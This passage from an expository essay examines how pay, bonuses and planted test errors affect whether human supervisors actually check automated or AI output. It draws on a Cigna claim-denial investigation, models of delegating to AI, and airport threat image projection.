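If half the bags contain weapons and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a searcher should report a weapon whenever r is above 1. If one bag in 100 contains a weapon, r has to be above 99. A searcher who sees a shape with r = 20 should therefore report it in the first situation but not in the second, even though the image is the same. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at one bag in 100 falls to 9.9, and the searcher should report the shape.

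Payoffs can counteract the effect of rarity on detection. In *Homo Economicus in Visual Search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) varied how often a target appeared and what people earned or lost for finding or missing it. With the same payoffs, people were more likely to miss a target when targets were rare, but larger rewards for detection restored their performance.

The remedy also produces more false alarms, because people report weaker evidence. The reward has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/p, just like the bonuses that lead to incentive collapse. If errors fell from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the penalty for a miss would have to become about a hundred times as large relative to the penalty for a false alarm. Wolfe and colleagues found another approach in 2007, when short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards. Airports similarly make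 targets more frequent by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans.

### What pay can and cannot change

The best-supported claim is that incentives affect where people look. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants caught failures easily when monitoring the gauges was their only task, and Cabrall and colleagues' drivers turned to the CDs when the car no longer required their input. An employer can influence this choice by paying more for checks or by removing competing work. Removing competing work may be more reliable because it does not require knowing the error rate.

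Part of the detection rate also depends on incentives, because people decide how long to study a page and how suspicious it must look before they report it. The search experiments show that rewards can change those decisions. Pay might help prevent automation bias even though training and instructions have failed to, because telling people to be careful doesn't change their other work or the reward for finishing it.

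A bonus cannot help a supervisor catch a fault that the display does not show or that they lack the knowledge to recognise. It also has limited effect when a supervisor's mind has wandered without their noticing, because they cannot decide to refocus until something brings them back. A bonus may make these lapses rarer or shorter, but an employer who relies on it is counting on no serious error occurring during one.

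An employer can find out whether supervisors are choosing not to look or failing to notice by giving some of them half an hour with no work except checking. If they start catching errors they used to miss, they had been skipping checks to keep up with their other work. If they still miss the errors, an eye tracker can show whether they looked in the right place.

If supervisors do well for the first half hour and then get worse, relieving them regularly may cost less than paying a bonus. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. Two supervisors who take turns, and do their other work in between, can monitor continuously and lose little more than the time spent on handovers.

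## When the supervisor's pay and the institution's interest differ

Checking often competes for time with other work in the same job. A clerk who approves payments has to get through the day's queue and also catch the errors in it. The firm can easily count the approved payments, but it can't easily tell how carefully the clerk read them. If it pays the clerk per approval, the clerk earns less by taking time to check.

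### Paying for output when care is hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard analysis of this problem. A principal-agent model describes someone who hires a person whose effort they can't observe. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version, the hired person has several tasks, or one task with several sides, such as volume and quality. For most of their results, they assume that the burden of the work depends only on the total attention it takes, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Factory workers on piece rates may produce more at the expense of quality. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drop whatever the tests don't measure, such as creative thinking.

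Suppose approving a payment takes the clerk ten seconds and a proper check takes another 30. The firm pays $0.10 per approved payment. A clerk who checks nothing approves 360 payments an hour and earns $36. Each check takes as long as three approvals, so it costs the clerk $0.30, the same k as in the first example. But here the firm's pay scheme creates the cost. If the firm doubles the rate to $0.20 to encourage hard work, a check costs the clerk $0.60.

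At a 2% error rate, each unchecked payment costs the firm $0.10 in wages and an average of $1.00 in errors. If the clerk, who earns $36 an hour, checks every payment, wages rise to $0.40 per payment and losses from errors fall to $0.20. The total cost per payment falls from $1.10 to $0.60, but the clerk processes 90 payments an hour instead of 360. A manager who sees only the number of payments will think the clerk is working less hard.

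Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. More generally, the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be for other activities that compete with it for attention. The result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without being paid for results. An hourly wage gives the clerk no new reason to check, but time spent checking no longer reduces their pay. If the clerk bears $5 of each uncaught error, a check is worth $0.08 to them, and they will do it if avoiding the effort is worth less than that to them.

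Besides paying a fixed wage, an employer can divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with stronger incentives, and give the other the rest. For example, one clerk could enter payments at a piece rate while another checks them for a fixed wage, but this fails if the second clerk also has a quota.

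### Doctors who signed denials in batches

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, according to internal documents and former employees, a program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments. Company doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

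Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said its reviews happen after treatment and so do not stop anyone from receiving care.

Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which allows about ten seconds per claim even if the doctor did nothing else during normal working hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken about five years, so even a diligent doctor could not have checked them all in the time available.

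The reporting does not link the scorecards to pay, and the doctors may have been doing everything their employer wanted. An ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna had previously paid for the test without reviewing the claims, and it would have lost money on these denials if each had needed a full review. The list made them profitable by removing most of the cost of checking.

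The patient bears the loss from a wrong denial. One patient spent months contesting a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency, until an independent reviewer found the test medically necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so an insurer that relies on appeals to find errors will learn little about how often its program is wrong.

The clerk's employer wants careful checks but pays for speed, so it can fix the problem by changing how it pays. But if an employer gains from skipping the check, paying doctors a fixed wage would not help, because the employer would still have no reason to give them time to read the files. Someone outside the firm then has to make unchecked denials expensive.

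### Choosing how much to delegate and check

Unlike the supervisors discussed so far, workers who use AI tools often decide for themselves what the machine does, which gives them another way to save effort. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI without checking the result, or give it to an AI and check the result. If a check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand.

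Workers in the model differ in two abilities. Efficiency, β, determines how much effort the task takes by hand, and verification ability, α, determines how many errors the worker finds for a given effort of checking. If the worker puts effort s into checking, on a scale from 0 to 1, the detection rate is

q = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2αs).

In the researchers' main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. The worker also loses 5 × (1 − β) points through the effort of doing the task by hand and s points through checking, but none by using the AI. The institution bears 30% of the points the worker loses through effort, for example through higher pay for heavier work.

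Take a worker with β = 0.5, for whom the task costs 2.5 points by hand. Working by hand brings the worker

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0,

while delegating without checking brings

0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1.

The worker gains 1.1 by delegating. The institution's payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9, a loss of 1.85, because the AI fails more often and the institution gets little of the benefit from the effort saved.

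Whether the worker checks depends on what an error is worth to them once they have found it. Redoing the task costs 2.5 and succeeds 75% of the time, and success instead of failure is worth 14 points to the worker. A detected error is therefore worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so a detection rate of 100% would be worth 2.8 points per task. The first bit of effort raises the detection rate by 2α per unit, so it gains the worker 2α × 2.8 = 5.6α and costs 1. The worker starts checking only if

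**α > 1 / 5.6 ≈ 0.18.**

For the institution, a detected error is worth 18.75 and a unit of checking effort costs 0.3, so once a worker has delegated, the institution benefits from at least some checking if the worker's α is above about 0.02.

The table follows from the researchers' formulas for a worker with β = 0.5. The last two columns compare delegation with working by hand.

| Verification ability α | Checking effort s | Errors found | Tasks done correctly | Change for the worker | Change for the institution |
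|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 65% | +1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 69% | +1.17 | −0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | +1.55 | +0.59 |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | +2.03 | +1.73 |

The worker is better off in every row. The institution breaks even only when α reaches about 0.37, so between 0.18 and 0.37 the worker checks the AI's output but still serves the institution less well than before. Nobody in this example is biased or mistaken about the AI. The worker with α = 0.10 knows that the AI is wrong 35% of the time and, given these payoffs, does best by not checking.

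The researchers chose illustrative numbers to make these effects visible. The institution has much more at stake than the worker, and the AI is cheap but less accurate than a person. The researchers also show how to fit the model to data from a study of radiologists, using one clinician who judged 38 cases. The clinician got all 14 findings right in about 17 cases when working alone and 15 with the AI, but took a third less time with the AI. A difference of two cases is too small to test the model, and the researchers present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's quantities from data.

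### Why behaviour can change suddenly

In this model, a small difference between workers can produce a large difference in what they do. A worker with α = 0.10 and β = 0.73 does everything by hand, while one with the same α and β = 0.71 delegates everything and checks nothing. With the second worker, the share of correct results drops from 75% to 65%, and the institution loses about 2.2 points per task.

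The switch is abrupt because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work they delegate. If delegating one task in ten is slightly better for them than delegating none, delegating all ten is better still. At β = 0.72, the effort saved exactly offsets the worker's expected loss from the AI's additional failures, so the worker is indifferent between delegating and not. Delegation would leave the institution much worse off, but its losses don't enter the worker's decision.

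There is another sudden switch among more efficient workers. At β = 0.8, working by hand is so easy that workers do better that way than by delegating without checks. Only when α passes about 0.35 does the worker switch from doing everything by hand to delegating everything and putting 0.75 units of effort into checking. They then find about 35% of the AI's errors, which is enough for them to benefit from the switch, but the institution ends up about 0.2 points worse off per task. Training that raises α from 0.34 to 0.36 would therefore harm the institution. Above about 0.39, the institution gains as well.

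Behavior changes gradually at some boundaries. For the worker with β = 0.5, checking effort rises gradually from zero as α passes 0.18. The abrupt switch between working by hand and delegating also becomes gradual if delegation gets more burdensome as a worker does more of it. With the small extra burden that Huang and colleagues try, 0.1 times the square of the share delegated, a worker with α = 0.10 delegates nothing at β = 0.72, half at 0.70 and everything at 0.68. A real workplace would probably look more like this, since people also differ in their payoffs and don't know them exactly. The worker's and institution's interests would still conflict, but a manager would have more warning.

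A better AI can also make things worse. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the value of β below which workers delegate without checking rises from 0.72 to 0.86. A worker with β = 0.8 and little ability to check now delegates work they used to do themselves. Their success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the institution loses one point per task. It would do better to give this worker no access to the AI.

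### Sharing the gains from success

The obvious remedy is to give the worker more of what the institution gains from a correct result. Huang and colleagues test a transfer of one point per success and find that it helps with some workers and hurts with others. The worker with α = 0.10 and β = 0.5 still delegates without checking and collects the extra point whenever the AI is right, so the institution loses another 0.65 points per task. The transfer would have to exceed about 8.4 points to get this worker to check anything, which is more than half of what a success is worth to the institution. This resembles incentive collapse, in that most of the money pays for the AI's successes.

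If the institution can observe checking, it can pay for that instead. A reward of 0.2 points per unit of effort lowers the α at which this worker starts checking from 0.18 to 0.14. Someone with α = 0.10 would start checking at a reward of about 0.44. But an institution rarely observes effort directly. It may see how long a page was open or whether someone ticked a box, and a worker paid for the time a page is open will leave it open without necessarily checking anything.

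The employer may also decide that careful work is no longer worth paying for. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) argue in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose careful work always produces a good result, worth 10 to the firm, while acceptable work does so 60% of the time. Before AI, careful work takes effort equivalent to 3 in pay, and acceptable work takes 2. The firm sees only the result. If it pays 3 for a good one, a worker who does careful work breaks even and one who does acceptable work loses 0.2 on average, so the worker takes care and the firm keeps 7.

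AI then reduces the effort of careful work to 2.5 and of acceptable work to 0.5. A worker who cuts corners now saves 2 in effort and has only a 40% chance of losing the pay, so the firm must offer at least 2 / 0.4 = 5 for a good result, which leaves it 10 − 5 = 5. If it instead pays a flat 0.5 and settles for acceptable work, it keeps 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5. The firm therefore stops paying for care, and its profit falls from 7 to 5.5 even though AI has made both kinds of work easier.

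Fahn and colleagues assume that the worker cannot owe the firm money after a bad result. The outcome depends on this assumption and on how unevenly AI reduces the two costs. They point out that workers who can start using AI on their own may do so even if both they and the firm end up worse off. On this account, a firm may redesign jobs so that nobody is assigned to verify results, which is harder to reverse than a badly chosen bonus.

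### A rule for accepting the AI's answer

A firm that does want care could pay people for answers they have worked out themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, first ask when a rational person accepts an AI's answer instead of solving the problem. Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right and P_H the probability that the person would be. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. (This β is a penalty, not the efficiency of the previous model, and λ plays the part of k.)

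Accepting brings P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β on average, which equals P_AI × (γ + β) − β. Solving brings P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ. The person accepts when the first is at least as large as the second. Cancelling β and dividing by γ + β gives

**P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).**

The last term is how much less accurate the AI can be than the person and still have its answer accepted. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving takes effort worth 1 penny, the term is 1/6. Someone who would be right 80% of the time then accepts the answer of an AI that is right only 65% of the time. Holstein and colleagues conclude that overreliance can come from the rewards alone, even in people who know exactly how accurate they and the AI are.

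They propose a bonus, θ, for solving a problem oneself and getting it right. This adds θ × P_H to the value of solving, so the rule becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β).

When θ = λ / P_H, the last term disappears and the person accepts the AI's answer only if the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. In the example, the bonus would be 1.25 pence.

But this bonus treats the person's effort as if it didn't matter. If a correct answer is worth only 10 pence to everyone together, it makes no sense to spend a penny of effort to raise the chance of one by five percentage points. Let S be the full value of getting an answer right instead of wrong. Solving is worthwhile overall when (P_H − P_AI) × S > λ, and the bonus that makes the person act accordingly at the point of indifference is

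θ = (λ / P_H) × (1 − (γ + β) / S).

With S at 10 pence and γ at 3, it is about 0.9 pence instead of 1.25. The two formulas nearly agree when errors are very costly and the person bears little of the loss, which is when an institution most needs people to check.

### What the bonuses bought

Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people from an online platform, split into three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, then either accepted the answer or classified the picture themselves on a separate screen. The researchers chose ten pictures on which people usually do better than the AI, ten on which the AI does better, and ten on which both do equally well. The AI was right on half of the 30.

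One group received only a reward for correct answers. A second had a static bonus, the same for every picture. The third had a dynamic bonus, twice as large but available only when the AI's confidence was below 50%. The maximum payout was £1.80 in each group.

| | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a correct answer | £0.06 | £0.03 | £0.03 |
| Bonus for solving it correctly | none | £0.03 | £0.06 if the AI is unsure |
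| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Solved, but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers than the group without a bonus did. The differences were very large, at 1.59 standard deviations for the static bonus and 1.34 for the dynamic one. But the percentages are hard to interpret exactly, because the researchers gave more weight to people whose behaviour hardly varied, such as those who never accepted an answer. This may explain why the static group's overall acceptance rate is 13.0%, which is lower than its rate for any of the three types of picture (15.4% to 29.7%).

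The effects on accuracy were tiny, at −0.10 standard deviations for the static bonus and +0.09 for the dynamic one. Holstein and colleagues report both as highly significant, with t values of −6.0 and 5.0. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60, these effects would give t values of about −0.6 and 0.5, which chance could easily produce. The weighting may have made the sample look larger than it was. The effects on acceptance are large enough to remain significant after correcting for this, but the claim that the dynamic bonus improves accuracy and the static bonus harms it is not well supported.

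Results for the different types of picture say more about what the money bought.

| | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People usually better: accepted | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| People usually better: correct | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| AI usually better: accepted | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| AI usually better: correct | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Equally good: accepted | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
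| Equally good: correct | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

The dynamic bonus's best result is a gain of about seven percentage points on the pictures where people usually do better. In theory, the money should help on these pictures, but a gain of this size (0.25 standard deviations) is uncertain with 60 people per group. The static bonus also made people accept the AI's answers less often on these pictures, but it did not make their answers better.

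On the pictures where the AI usually does better, the static group turned down most of its answers and was still slightly more accurate than the group without a bonus. Part of the explanation is that people declined the AI's answer and then entered it themselves, which Holstein and colleagues call gaming. One participant said they would tend to solve a picture for the bonus even if the AI was right. Some matches between a participant's answer and the AI's are not gaming, because anyone who solves a picture correctly will agree with the AI whenever it is right. The static group also solved more pictures, which alone would produce more matches. But the participants' comments leave little doubt that some were collecting a bonus for entering an answer the AI had already given them.

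The size of the static bonus probably contributed. The researchers set it so that always solving and always accepting would earn the same, assuming that solving takes 20 seconds per picture. The static group solved most of the pictures and still averaged no more than about 11 seconds on each, so solving paid much better than intended.

People offered the dynamic bonus reported a higher mental workload and completed fewer pictures. Multiplying the averages suggests that they each gave about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the static one. An employer with a long queue to clear might prefer the static bonus or no bonus.

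Both bonus groups also earned half as much as the first group for a correct answer they had accepted, so some of the drop in acceptance may come from this pay cut and not from the bonus. In the rule above, a lower γ should make people more willing to accept the AI's answer when no bonus is on offer. A firm that copies the dynamic scheme may therefore weaken checking in the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

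### Clear instructions as an alternative to pay

People may also do careless work because they don't know what careful work involves. A 2023 experiment varied the instructions and pay given to 307 data annotators, who label the examples used to train AI models. Some received clear rules, while others received vague standards that left more to their judgement, much as a speed limit of 50 km/h differs from an order to drive at a reasonable speed. Some annotators in each group could also earn extra money.

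Annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with vague standards. Extra pay also helped, and the group with both was the most accurate, at 87.5%. But clear rules raised accuracy more cheaply, and annotators found them more helpful and the task less difficult.

The size of these effects may not carry over from labelling pictures to supervising machines, but the reasoning probably does. A clerk who knows that every invoice must show a matching order number can check a payment faster and miss fewer errors than one told to look for anything unusual. The rule lowers k and raises q, while a bonus changes neither unless the clerk responds with more effort. But a rule covers only the errors its author thought of, and a clerk who earns a bonus for following it has little reason to look for others.

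### When a bonus buys care

A bonus makes people more careful when effort would change the answer and the bonus is roughly enough to make up for that effort. Suppose someone who solves a problem themselves would be right 80% of the time, the effort is as bad to them as losing 1 penny, and any correct answer earns them 3 pence. The table shows what they would do at each level of AI accuracy.

| Bonus for a correct answer of one's own | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
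|---|---|---|
| None | accepts | accepts |
| 1.25 pence | solves | accepts |
| 3 pence | solves | solves |

Without a bonus, the person accepts answers from an AI that is less accurate than they are. The 3-pence bonus overcorrects by making them replace the answers of an AI that is more accurate than they are. If they do the work honestly, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. If they copy the AI's answer, the error rate stays at 10%, but the firm pays 6 pence for an answer it could have had for 3.

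To set the right bonus, the firm has to know how accurate the person is, how much effort checking takes them, and how accurate the AI is on that kind of case. The person's accuracy and effort vary from one person to another, and the firm can't observe them directly. The dynamic scheme avoids part of the problem by using the AI's confidence to decide where to offer a bonus, but this works only if the confidence scores are accurate, because the scheme pays nothing extra for catching an error the AI made with high confidence.

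The firm could rule out copying by paying only for correct answers that differ from the AI's. The bonus then becomes a bounty for each error caught, which has to grow as errors become rarer. If the firm paid for disagreement alone, the easiest way to earn the bonus would be to override the AI at random, so a count of overrides is as poor a measure of care as a count of approvals.

All of these bonuses require the firm to know which answers are correct. Holstein and colleagues had the correct label for every picture, but a firm that knew every answer would not need anyone to check the AI. Outside the laboratory, a firm can therefore pay for correctness only on cases it verifies later or on errors it has planted.

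## Testing supervisors with planted errors

A firm that plants an error knows the right answer in advance. If it mixes a few wrong payments into the clerk's queue, it can see within a day or two whether the clerk finds them, even if the program's own errors are too rare to appear that month. It can also pay the clerk for each planted error corrected. The clerk then has a reason to check every payment, because any of them could be planted.

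### Taking money from the till

The economic theory of such tests comes from Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), which examines how to pay a monitor when checking takes effort and nobody else can tell whether the monitor checked. Rahman's 2010 working version begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays a bonus for reporting that everything matches, he can report that without counting too, and a fixed wage gives him no reason to count.

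In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob can be sure of his pay only by counting. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his pay for reporting it, but he should still report any gap he finds as long as Ann takes money much more often than the waiters do.

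In Rahman's first formal example, an owner employs a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday 1 in effort, and monitoring costs Robinson 1. The owner usually asks Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk, and pays Robinson only if his report matches what Friday was told. Suppose the owner asks for work 90% of the time. Robinson gets 1/0.9 (about 1.11) for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1 = 10 for correctly reporting shirking. If he monitors, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting his effort. If he always reports work without looking, he earns 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1 on average, and if he always reports shirking, he earns 0.1 × 10 = 1. Monitoring leaves him no worse off than guessing, and slightly higher payments make it the better choice.

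The owner loses some of Friday's work when he is told to shirk as a test. If Friday is told to shirk only once in 1,000 times, the loss is tiny, but the owner must then pay Robinson 1,000 for catching him. Rahman notes that real employers may be unable to make such large payments. He also suggests giving Friday a secret instruction that doesn't reduce his work, such as changing the colour of his socks.

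The contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, because both can then avoid their work. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, finds a more general limit. When guardians without ethical motives watch one another in a chain, nobody monitors the guardians if rewards and punishments are limited and neighbours can bargain away punishments. Even when software plants the errors, the employees who prepare them could still warn the clerk, and clerks can tell one another which cases are tests.

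### A bonus that does not depend on the error rate

Yin and colleagues apply a similar idea to people who check an AI's answers. With probability ρ, the employer turns a case into a sentinel task by making the AI give a wrong answer. The employer knows the right answer and pays a bonus b if the worker submits it. The worker can't collect the bonus by flagging every case, because a flag without the right answer earns nothing.

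For the clerk, a check finds a planted error with probability ρ × q, so checking pays when ρ × q × b is at least k. The smallest sufficient bonus is

**b = k / (ρ × q).**

If a check costs $0.30 and finds 80% of errors, and the firm plants errors in 5% of cases, the bonus for finding one must be at least $0.30 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $7.50. A clerk who checks everything earns it in 4% of cases, so the firm pays an average of $0.30 per case. The bonus doesn't depend on the program's error rate p, so it stays the same however reliable the program becomes, and the scheme avoids incentive collapse.

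Yin and colleagues derive a more general version for a worker who can choose any level of effort e. The worker finds a share q(e) of errors at a personal cost of c(e), and adds effort until a little more would bring in only as much as it costs:

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e),

where the primes stand for the change in each quantity with a little more effort. (This is for a worker who is indifferent to risk.) In the simplest example, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so the worker chooses e = ρ × b. Planting errors in 10% of cases and paying a bonus of 8 produces an effort of 0.8, and the worker finds 80% of the errors. The average bonus is 0.64 per case, twice the effort's cost of 0.32. The worker still receives a rent, but it doesn't grow as the AI improves.

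The scheme works like the bounty for real errors, except that the employer decides how often there is something to find. With the clerk's numbers, the employer can choose among these combinations:

| Share of cases with a planted error | Smallest bonus | Average bonus per case | How often a clerk who checks everything earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $37.50 | $0.30 | once in 125 cases |
| 5% | $7.50 | $0.30 | once in 25 cases |
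| 20% | $1.88 | $0.30 | once in about 6 cases |

Frequent small bonuses give the clerk a steadier income. If 5% of payments are planted errors, a clerk who handles 90 payments an hour earns a bonus about every 17 minutes. A bounty for real errors, at an error rate of 0.2%, would come about once in seven hours. But planted errors also take up the clerk's time. At 5%, they add about 53 payments for every 1,000 real ones, and at 20% they add 250.

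The best share of sentinel tasks can be high. Yin and colleagues study an employer who uses workers' answers to estimate an average and learns nothing new from sentinel tasks. In one of their examples, overhead is 1 per task, the bonus is 2 and sentinel tasks cost almost nothing to make, and their formula gives a best share of 31%. Planting fewer would give the employer a larger number of useful answers, but the worker would take less care over them.

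Planted errors also give clerks a reason to act on the errors they find. Suppose again that stopping a payment with a real error causes the clerk trouble equivalent to losing $10. If the program is wrong in 0.2% of cases and the firm plants errors in 5%, about 96% of the errors a clerk finds are planted. Stopping a payment with an error then brings the clerk about $7.20 in expected bonus and $0.37 in expected trouble, so a clerk who can't tell planted errors from real ones will stop both.

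This makes checks affordable, but each one still has to be worth its cost. At an error rate of 0.2%, the scheme costs the firm about $316 in bonuses for every 1,000 real payments. That is worth paying if a bad payment does $50,000 of damage, but not if it does $50.

### Why ordinary test questions are not enough

Companies that pay people to label data have long mixed in questions whose answers they already know. According to Yin and colleagues, companies use these questions, called gold items, to screen workers, decide how much weight to give each worker's answers, and trigger bonuses or penalties. Rahman gives the example of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where workers who judge the quality of images occasionally get one whose quality is already known.

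Test questions with known answers can expose a worker who answers at random. They are much less useful when the worker sees an AI's answer first, because the AI usually gets them right too. Suppose the firm knows the correct result for 5% of the payments, leaves the program's work on them unchanged, and pays the clerk a reward for each one that ends up correct. At an error rate of 2%, checking raises the clerk's chance of the reward by only 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.08%. The reward must be at least $375 to make checking worthwhile, and at least $3,750 at an error rate of 0.2%. Yin and colleagues' impossibility theorems cover this kind of test, and avoiding incentive collapse requires a test that contains an AI error.

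### Simulated annotators

Yin and colleagues used simulated annotators, not people, in their experiments. These labelled existing data, including a Pew Research Center survey about the 2020 US election and a set of protein measurements. Each simulated annotator put in the effort that the theory predicts and corrected an AI error with the probability corresponding to that effort.

The researchers wanted to estimate a quantity, such as the share of Americans who approved of Joe Biden's messages after the election, as precisely as possible on a fixed budget. Their method combines planted errors with a rule for choosing which cases to label. They compared it with three others that paid for an effort level of 0.8, and it reached the same precision with about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the protein data.

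These savings may be overstated. The algorithm printed in the paper leaves the bonuses out of the cost per task, although the formula in the main text includes them. If the simulations followed the printed algorithm, the method spent up to twice its budget.

In another simulation, the annotators reacted to the bonus only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected. The method still outperformed the others, so an employer may not need to know exactly how people respond to pay. But people could respond in ways the simulation leaves out, such as by looking for signs that a case is a test.

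### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Many airports test security screeners on the job with threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item. If the software inserted the item, a message tells them so, and they examine the bag's image again without it. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag or test it for explosives.

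In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport put them in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them this way. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

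The researchers checked whether the scores reflect how well screeners find real objects by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item.

In the covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items, a lower rate than for the inserted images. The gap may be partly due to how cleverly the testers packed, but Buser and colleagues caution that a screener who finds 90% of inserted images will probably find a smaller share of real threats. Covert tests also cover searches by hand, which inserted images cannot test.

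The study supports using the scores to compare people. It doesn't show how much the inserted images improve detection, because every screener at the airport worked with them.

Fictional weapons might help by making targets less rare, since people miss a larger share of rare targets. The earlier rule for reporting a suspicious shape gives an idea of the possible effect. If one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a shape is worth reporting only if it is at least 9,999 times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in one without. Once 2.9% of bags contain a real or fictional weapon, the threshold drops to about 33, provided the screener minds missing a fictional weapon as much as a real one. The lower threshold also leads to more false alarms, which Buser and colleagues could not count because the software recorded only the total number of bags rejected,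 many of them for liquids or laptops.

Making threats seem more common can also backfire. A screener who sees weapons only in inserted images may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it inserted nothing. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

### Recognising the test

A supervisor who can spot planted errors without a proper check has little reason to check anything else. Suppose the clerk recognises half of the planted payments at a glance, perhaps because they all use the same invented supplier. Only about 2.6% of the remaining payments contain a planted error, so at a bonus of $7.50 a check is worth $0.15 and the clerk stops checking. The firm sees a score of 50% on planted errors even though the clerk finds no real ones.

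The firm could get the clerk to start checking again by raising the bonus to about $14.60. But it would also pay that amount for every planted error the clerk recognises at a glance, and its average cost would rise from $0.30 to about $0.66 per case. The clerk would find 90% of planted errors and 80% of real ones.

Partial recognition therefore makes the scheme more expensive, but the scheme still works. Yin and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The incentive to check depends on how likely workers think it is that an apparently ordinary case is a test. In one simulation, annotators estimated this probability at 20% below the true share of planted errors, and the method did somewhat worse but still beat the others. If workers can identify every planted error before making any effort, they no longer have an incentive to check ordinary cases.

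Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI really made and someone later corrected. These look like ordinary errors because they are real, but if the system is very reliable, an employer will need a long time to collect enough of them. The employer can instead create as many errors as it wants by altering correct answers, but these may show signs that they were planted. When the answer is a number, a small change may fall within the range that a careful worker would accept, while a large one is obvious.

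It matters less that a planted error is easy to recognise as artificial if supervisors can recognise it only after a full check. A proofreader who has to read a whole page to find a planted mistake has already read everything else on it, so recognising the mistake as artificial saves no work.

Screeners recognise some inserted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from the airport where they worked. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Sometimes the inserted object appeared to pass through another one, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle among neatly packed things. In other images it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

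The raters had an hour of instruction on what to look for and could take their time, so they may have noticed more than they would at a busy checkpoint. But they rarely see real bombs, so they may not know when the colour of a fictional one is wrong.

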